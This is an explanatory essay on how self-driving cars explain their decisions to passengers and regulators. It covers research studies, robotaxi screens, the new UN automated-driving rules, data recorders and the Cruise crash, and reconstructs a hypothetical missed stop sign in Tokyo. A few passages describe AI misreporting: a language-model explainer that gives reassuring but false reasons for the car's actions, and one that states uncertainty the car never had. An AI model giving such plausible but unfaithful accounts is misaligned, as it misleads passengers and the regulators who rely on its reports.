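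In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in how people word driving explanations. They used language models to sort the written explanations in BDD-X, the American dashcam dataset, into 32 kinds of situation. Explanations about obeying rules were usually compact, such as "The car stops at the red light". Those about sudden hazards were often a single short clause, while those about planned lane changes and overtaking were longer. Zadeh and colleagues recommend following these patterns and keeping urgent messages brief. Brief messages suit the limited time available, but the researchers did not test the wording on passengers.

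Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated taxi that explains its actions only when they depart from the rider's request. The rider can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. A language model compares the request with the car's action and a summary of the surroundings. If the action conflicts with the request for a safety reason, another prompt produces a message. When a rider had asked for speed and the car slowed near a traffic light, the message gave the light as the reason and ended "Your safety is my top priority!"

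This approach avoids constant commentary and gives a contrastive explanation, which tells the rider why the car did this instead of what the rider wanted. The 2024 review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* reports that contrastive explanations helped people's understanding most in one earlier study.

However, the language model does not receive the driving network's internal calculations. It is instructed to pick the most safety-relevant factor nearby and explain it in a reassuring tone. If the car slowed because of a software fault near a traffic light, the message would probably still give the light as the reason. The design could therefore produce convincing explanations that do not match the car's actual reasons, and passengers cannot detect the mismatch. Braoui and colleagues judged the messages themselves, without passengers. In a separate test, the system correctly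 interpreted 32 of 33 requests, but it mistook a request to stop for a request for comfort.

In Tokyo, this system might explain the hard braking to a rider who had asked for comfort. It would probably give no explanation when the car passed the stop sign, because driving smoothly through the junction matched the rider's request.

### What robotaxi screens show

Deng and He rode with three Chinese services, Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, between October 2025 and January 2026. Passengers could use in-car screens to follow the route and remaining time, play music or contact customer support. One interviewee had seen roadworks marked on the map and took this to mean that the car had detected them. Kaufman and colleagues note that Tesla and Waymo also use in-car displays.

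The explanations were basic. One frequent rider said the system seemed to repeat the same sentence about traffic being "a bit complex". Another passenger's robotaxi met a second robotaxi at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing that there was a car ahead, but not how the standoff would end. A third passenger saw the warning "sensor lost" and did not know whether it mattered.

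Information about what to do in an emergency was worse. On one ride, the car drove so slowly that the first author panicked and wanted to stop it. She saw no emergency button, but eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen. A remote safety driver then stopped the car. Nobody explained the incident then or later. In Pony.ai cars, the researchers found an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but nothing inside the car explained it. They also found that a safety video and a door sign gave different instructions for opening the door in an emergency.

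Interviewees suggested teaching passengers about emergency controls while they wait for the car. Some also wanted a physical button that works without a network connection. These changes would help a frightened passenger more than a better description of the traffic would.

### Simulators, real rides and different countries

The studies differ in how close they come to riding in a driverless car.

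| Study | Participants | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 student drivers | Driving simulator |
| Shen and colleagues | 18 people imagining a ride | Real dashcam video, online |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 passengers | Virtual reality |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 people imagining a ride | Simulated video, online |
| Hamid and colleagues | 41 passengers | Virtual reality |
| Deng and He | 18 users and the two authors | Real robotaxi rides |

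Only Deng and He studied real driverless rides. They did not vary the messages, so their work shows what riders ask for but not what effect a message would have. The experiments can isolate that effect, but nobody in them was in danger.

It is not clear which way this biases the results. *Portobello* (2024) compared a laboratory simulator with one used on real roads, and several participants felt more nervous on the road. But in *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (2020), people who had taken real test rides generally reported less anxiety than people who answered online. The rides may have calmed them, or calmer people may have been more willing to ride.

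None of the six studies compares passengers from different countries. Hamid and colleagues cite earlier research in which cultural context affected how people judged a car's explanations, so preferences may well differ between countries. Zadeh and colleagues warn that their American wording patterns may not carry over to other languages and driving cultures. Both the American survey and the Chinese interviews suggest that people want explanations after near-crashes or hard braking. Differences between the two are harder to interpret because the survey respondents rated video clips, while the interviewees discussed real rides. The developer of a service in Tokyo would need to test messages written in Japanese with local passengers.

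### Three messages for the Tokyo passenger

The car could give the passenger any of these messages:

- **What happened:** "The car braked hard and has stopped. It did not touch anyone."
- **Why:** "The car braked because a cyclist crossed in front."
- **What the system was unsure of:** "The car was unsure about a sign before the junction. Staff are checking whether it should have stopped."

The message about what happened may calm a passenger who couldn't see whether the car hit the cyclist. But the passenger already felt the braking, and the message gives no reason for it. The students in the Mustang simulator rated the car higher when they heard a reason, and robotaxi users in China asked for one after hard braking.

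The message about the cyclist is the best-supported immediate explanation. It has to name the right road user, because in the video experiment, confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist was enough to reduce confidence. It also has to be short, because the Tokyo car has to stop from 8 metres per second within 8 metres, which takes two seconds of even braking. Saying "Braking for a cyclist" takes most of that time, so the passenger cannot hear it before the car acts.

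But because the explanation leaves out the stop sign, the passenger may conclude that the car handled the event well and trust it more, even though the event should have lowered their trust.

The message about the sign gives the passenger a reason to reconsider the ride and something to cite in a complaint. It would probably also make the passenger more anxious, though some extra anxiety would be justified, since the car had just missed a stop sign. In the virtual-reality rides, anxiety rose when messages revealed frequent errors. Those messages presented mistakes as facts, however, and admitting doubt may affect people differently. Hamid and colleagues cite research suggesting that communicating uncertainty can help people judge what a system can do.

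However, the car may be unable to produce this message. If its software never detected the sign, or classified it as a yield sign with high confidence, there was no uncertainty to report. A language model could still write a fluent sentence saying the car was unsure, but it would be false. In that case, the information has to come from the supervisor, who could see the sign, or from staff who review the recording.

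The evidence therefore favours giving the information in stages. During the braking, the car plays "Braking for a cyclist". Once it has stopped, it plays a second message saying that it will wait for the supervisor and explaining how to end the ride. After staff have reviewed the recording, the company sends a written account that includes the time, the place, the missed stop sign and a contact for complaints. The delayed messages in *When2Talk* remained useful after 20 seconds, but the study did not test waits of hours for an account of a near-crash.

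## What a regulator needs to judge a decision

The company's answer to the Tokyo passenger covers a single event. The regulator also has to judge whether the system is safe enough to drive in Tokyo at all, which depends on how it handles thousands of junctions. The regulator therefore needs both an explanation of the missed sign and the system's general driving record, since neither can be inferred from the other.

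### Two sets of United Nations rules

Most new law on automated driving concerns general safety. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published on the law blog Inside Global Tech shortly before the vote, explained that the two sets share a technical foundation but differ in legal force.

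| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on parties that apply it | Template for national rules |
| Approval by another party | Recognised by parties that apply it | No automatic recognition |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Adopted; each party decides what to do with it |

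A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one fifth of the parties do so, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* incorrectly reported that it would enter into force in about a month, along with the other new rules. A country can still opt out by notifying the UN that it disagrees or does not intend to apply the regulation from that date.

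The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each party is expected to begin that process and must notify WP.29 if it decides it cannot adopt the rules. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not adopt the regulation as law, although the regulation may influence American regulators.

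### What a manufacturer has to show

Traditional vehicle rules set tests that a car passes or fails. The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management system and its monitoring of cars in service, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) excerpts his explanation from the UN meeting reports.

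A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. For Tokyo, one small part of the argument might be:

- Claim: the car stops at every stop sign in its operational design domain.
- Argument: perception recognises every design of stop sign used there, and the planner stops at the line whenever perception reports one.
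- Evidence: recognition tests on Japanese signs, simulated approaches to junctions and supervised drives.

An assessor can challenge a company's argument or its evidence. Suppose the company reports 99% success in 10,000 sign-recognition tests. If 9,900 of the signs were American octagons and 100 were Japanese triangles, the system could have missed every triangle. The assessor needs separate results for each type of sign. Draft UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests judging test coverage by the driving environment, the skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules, and says that none of these is enough alone.

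The number of tests matters too. If the system recognises all $n$ signs in a test, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A car that recognises all 100 triangular signs in a test could still miss up to 3% of such signs on the road. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a perfect result on about 3,000 signs. Both figures hold only if the test signs resemble those the car will meet, so tests on sunny afternoons provide little evidence of how well it recognises signs at dusk.

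The safety management system covers how the company works, including how it finds hazards, assigns responsibility and controls changes to the software. Sidley reports that the draft required periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor could check whether the company compares a new country's signs with its training data before the first drive there. Skipping that step would be a serious weakness, and the auditor could find it without testing a car. But a company can follow the procedure and still produce software that misreads a sign, so the audit cannot replace tests.

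Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulator is credible. Authorities can then run their own tests, which the draft guidance allows them to base on claims in the safety case. For example, a Japanese assessor could test a claim about stop signs by driving the car past twenty of them at dusk.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports the safety case but warns that it can become a paperwork exercise if nobody independent examines it. It also wants objective criteria for comparing a system with a "competent and careful" driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance lets the manufacturer choose the method, but the manufacturer has to explain the choice and account for national differences. This flexibility is useful because careful driving differs between Tokyo and Phoenix, but it makes safety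 cases from different manufacturers hard to compare.

### Local traffic law and foreign approvals

The UN rules require a car to obey traffic law within its operational design domain. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle licensing authorities, asked for more explicit duties to obey all traffic safety laws wherever the car operates, to recognise local signs and signals, and to document how the system handles differences between regions.

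That documentation would have helped in Tokyo. Sidley lists what the manufacturer must describe about its domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A manufacturer could cover every item without mentioning the shape of a stop sign. The proposed guidance on areas with different traffic laws would help, but it would create no new obligations.

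This gap matters more when countries recognize each other's approvals. If Germany and Japan both apply Regulation No. 185 and a German authority approves a car under it, Japan has to accept the approval without repeating the tests. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise also apply to authorities that receive an approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. If the manufacturer wants to sell the car in Japan, the German authority would therefore need to judge whether the car can read Japanese signs, or make clear that its approval does not cover them.

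An approval form could list the countries whose rules the authority has checked. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) included such an entry for member states and areas. AAMVA also wants countries to recognise each other's findings about a system's abilities, which is hard to reconcile with its other request without such a list.

Vehicle approval is also separate from permission to run a service. Since 2023, a driverless service in Japan has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which lets local officials ask about Tokyo's signs. The UN drafting group has listed a review of mutual recognition as future work. It also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

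### Reports and recordings after approval

Once cars are in service, manufacturers have to monitor them, investigate safety problems and report to the authorities. According to Consumer Reports, the draft describes three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

Each car also needs a data storage system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the system saves a time-stamped entry whenever an automated feature switches on or off, the car leaves its operational design domain, or the car responds to a failure. It also saves a continuous record of the car's movements and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to the draft Global Technical Regulation that made camera images mandatory from seven seconds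 before the trigger to seven seconds after.

Fourteen seconds of images would be enough for the Tokyo event. Suppose the car crossed the stop line at 8 metres per second and began braking hard two seconds later. If the braking triggered the recorder, the images would start when the car was still 40 metres from the line, and would show the sign.

But the car hit nobody, so a recorder triggered only by collisions would have saved none of these images. Hard braking could be used as a trigger, but it happens often in ordinary traffic. Two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, objected to a similar trigger in heavy vehicles on these grounds, arguing that it is too sensitive for data that must be stored for several months. A company running a trial could avoid the problem by saving the recording whenever its supervisor reports a near miss.

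None of the requirements that Sidley, Inside Global Tech and GlobalAutoRegs describe obliges a car or its manufacturer to give reasons for a single decision. The closest is a proposal for the guidance on approval tests. If a test car is in a collision, the manufacturer would have to find and explain the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show how it has dealt with the cause before receiving approval. Collisions after approval go through the reporting process instead. The proposal covers only collisions, so it would not require an explanation of the missed stop sign in Tokyo.

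### Rules in Britain, Europe, America and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to providing for the investigation of individual events. It allows the government to authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame, and it makes withholding certain safety information from the authorities an offence. Much of the system still depends on secondary legislation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects UN standards to shape the technical requirements, while the Act governs authorisation, licensing and supervision on the road.

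The European Union approves the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles before sale. According to the European Commission, its regulation combines performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Member states can still regulate where these vehicles drive and how safely they operate in local transport services, so a car with European approval may also need permission from a city or national authority.

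In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a problem appears. It requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and an amendment in effect since June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious ones. NHTSA (2026) sought approval to keep collecting the reports, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. The requirement covers crashes, so a near miss like the one in Tokyo would not need a report. Consumer Reports wants each report to state whether the car was outside its domain and whether remote staff were involved.

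China has admitted automated cars from selected manufacturers through pilot projects, and a mandatory standard for their data recorders took effect in January 2026. That month, a Chinese representative told the UN group that China's regulation would build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China's method for testing whether cars obey its traffic rules covers 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. A list this detailed could explicitly include the local stop sign, unlike a general promise to obey the law.

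### Whether a passenger has a right to an explanation

Authorities receive information under these laws. A passenger who wants an explanation might turn to two European laws instead, although Japanese law would govern the ride in Tokyo.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess credit or job applications. The Act leaves most requirements for AI in type-approved vehicles to vehicle law, so Article 86 does not cover a car's decision to brake. Article 86 also excludes safety components used to manage road traffic, although the Act lists them as high-risk.

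Data-protection law does not help much either. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions based on their personal data. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. If a robotaxi company's software banned a customer because of their account history, the customer could probably use this right. But braking for a cyclist is not a decision about the passenger based on the passenger's data. The passenger could still ask the company for a copy of their personal data, such as the trip record and video from inside the car.

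An injured passenger has a stronger position in court. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person presents a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The Tokyo passenger was not hurt and would have no such claim.

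### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco shows why an investigator cannot rely on the company's account. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to roughly 12 km/h.

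Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. In findings that Cruise published in January 2024, they traced the dragging to a series of errors. The software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, to which it was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them, but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of her after the impact.

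If the car had reported a reason for its manoeuvre, it might have been "pulling over after a collision". That would have described the manoeuvre accurately and sounded responsible. But it would have left out that the car had misidentified the type of collision and that a person was under it, which are the facts a regulator most needed to know.

The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and tried to show them video of the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, they did not mention the dragging aloud, and internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it.

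On 24 October, the California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. In November 2024, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

The car's data contained what the regulators needed, but they lacked direct access to it, and the account they received ended too early. The UN rules require stored data to be protected from manipulation and retrievable through a standard electronic interface, and the manufacturer must explain how to interpret it. That would make investigators less dependent on a company's presentation. A recording that ends seven seconds after the first impact could miss what happens before the car finally stops, so investigators would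 also need the data from any later movement.

### A record of the Tokyo event

The Cruise crash shows what an investigator needs to explain a single decision. The investigator needs camera images to see what was there, and the list of detected objects because only that list shows how the software classified it. The investigator also needs to know which rule the software applied and which other actions it considered, such as staying still after the collision.

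TRL, a British transport research company, worked with collision investigators to sort possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", according to TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*. The table shows an invented record that would explain the Tokyo event, assuming a car with separate modules for perception and planning.

| Item | Record | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped sensor data | Sign visible from 40 metres before the line; cyclist hidden by a parked van until half a second before the braking | The car had time to react to the sign but not to the cyclist |
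| Software version and settings | Version number, random seed, country set to Japan | Which other cars are affected, and how to repeat the decision |
| Detected objects | "Yield sign", 91% confidence | The software detected the sign but misclassified it |
| Applied rule | Give way to crossing traffic; no traffic detected | The planner acted on the wrong label |
| Rejected options | Keep speed, cost 3; stop at the line, cost 8 | The planner considered stopping and rejected it |
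| Human actions | No braking by the supervisor; no contact with remote staff | Nobody overrode the system |
| Evidence from the safety case | 5,000 stop signs tested, all American octagons | The company had not tested this type of sign |

The record suggests that the wrong label caused the car to drive through. To check this, the investigator should first rerun the same software on the unchanged recorded data, because a replay that fails to reproduce the original decision cannot explain it. The investigator then changes one factor at a time. If the software uses random numbers, each test needs several runs.

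| Change | Result in the replay |
|---|---|
| None | The car crosses the line at 8 metres per second, then brakes hard |
| Remove the cyclist | The car crosses the line and does not brake |
| Replace the triangle with an American octagon | The car stops at the line |
| Leave the image alone but change the label from "yield" to "stop" | The car stops at the line |

Changing only the sign's label shows whether the error came from perception or planning. With the new label, the planner adds 40 to the penalty for keeping speed because doing so would break a traffic rule, which raises the total from 3 to 43. The penalty for stopping remains 8, so the planner selects stopping. The company therefore needs to correct how the software recognises the sign, but doesn't need to change its rule for stop signs.

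Once the car in a replay brakes earlier than the real car did, the recorded images no longer match its position. To follow the rest of the manoeuvre, the investigator needs a simulator that generates new images, and its errors could affect the result. In this case, it may be enough to check whether the software plans to stop while the car is still approaching the line.

The last row of the record helps the regulator decide what to do about the trial as a whole. The company claimed in its safety case that the car stops at every stop sign in its domain, but it had not tested the car on the type used in Tokyo. Every car with this software would probably misread other signs of the same design, so the regulator has good reason to pause the trial or keep the cars away from junctions with stop signs. It should also ask why the company's safety management system did not catch the omission.

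If the company had instead tested 3,000 Japanese stop signs in varied conditions without a miss, the regulator would look for something unusual about this sign, such as low sun behind it or a branch across it. A replay with the glare removed could test whether the sun was the cause, and if it was, a restriction at certain times of day might be enough.

An end-to-end system provides less of this record. The investigator can still edit the images but cannot simply change the sign's label. If the system also writes a reasoning trace, the investigator needs to test whether that text influenced the path. Regulators could require manufacturers to keep a runnable copy of every software version, whichever design they use.

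Manufacturers may object that this would expose trade secrets. An independent laboratory could run the replays under a confidentiality agreement and give the regulator the results. After Cruise's incomplete reports, a regulator would be unwise to let a company choose and run the tests on its own.

### Whether good crash statistics make explanations unnecessary

Regulators could reasonably judge driving systems by their results. They license human drivers who pass a test and take action against those who drive badly, without asking them to explain every time they brake. Drivers' explanations are often unreliable, and explanations from software can be too. Waymo reports that its American cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If a system is that much safer, suspending it until engineers can explain one odd decision could lead to more injuries, because people would travel in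 more dangerous cars instead.

This argument is convincing for everyday decisions, and a written reason for each one would not show that a car is safe. Crash statistics are the best evidence of a system's overall safety, provided they include the distance driven. Consumer Reports also says that American crash reports need mileage to be useful.

But statistics from one country may not apply in another, and a new service has few of its own. Suppose human drivers in a city have one serious crash for every 2 million kilometres. If serious crashes occur independently at an average rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $m$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, a fleet that has had no serious crashes needs to drive

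$$m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx 3\times 2\ \text{million}=6\ \text{million kilometres}.$$

A trial with 100 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would take 300 days to cover 6 million kilometres. A single serious crash would extend the trial, and a major software update could make the distance driven before it less relevant. Until the trial ends, near misses and broken traffic rules are some of the best evidence the regulator has, and it can interpret them only by finding their causes.

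A rare fault may not show up in even a large fleet's statistics. Investigating one crash revealed that Cruise's driverless cars might drive on with a person trapped underneath, and the company could then change the software in every car. In its recall, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by then. Cruise's overall crash rate could therefore have looked good for years without revealing the fault.

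One proposal for the UN guidance would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. For the missed stop sign, frequency depends on the cause. If the software misreads every Japanese stop sign, the fault could recur dozens of times a day in each car. If the software misreads a sign only when the sun is directly behind it, the fault may recur a few times a year. A replay can distinguish between these cases, unlike a count of one near miss.
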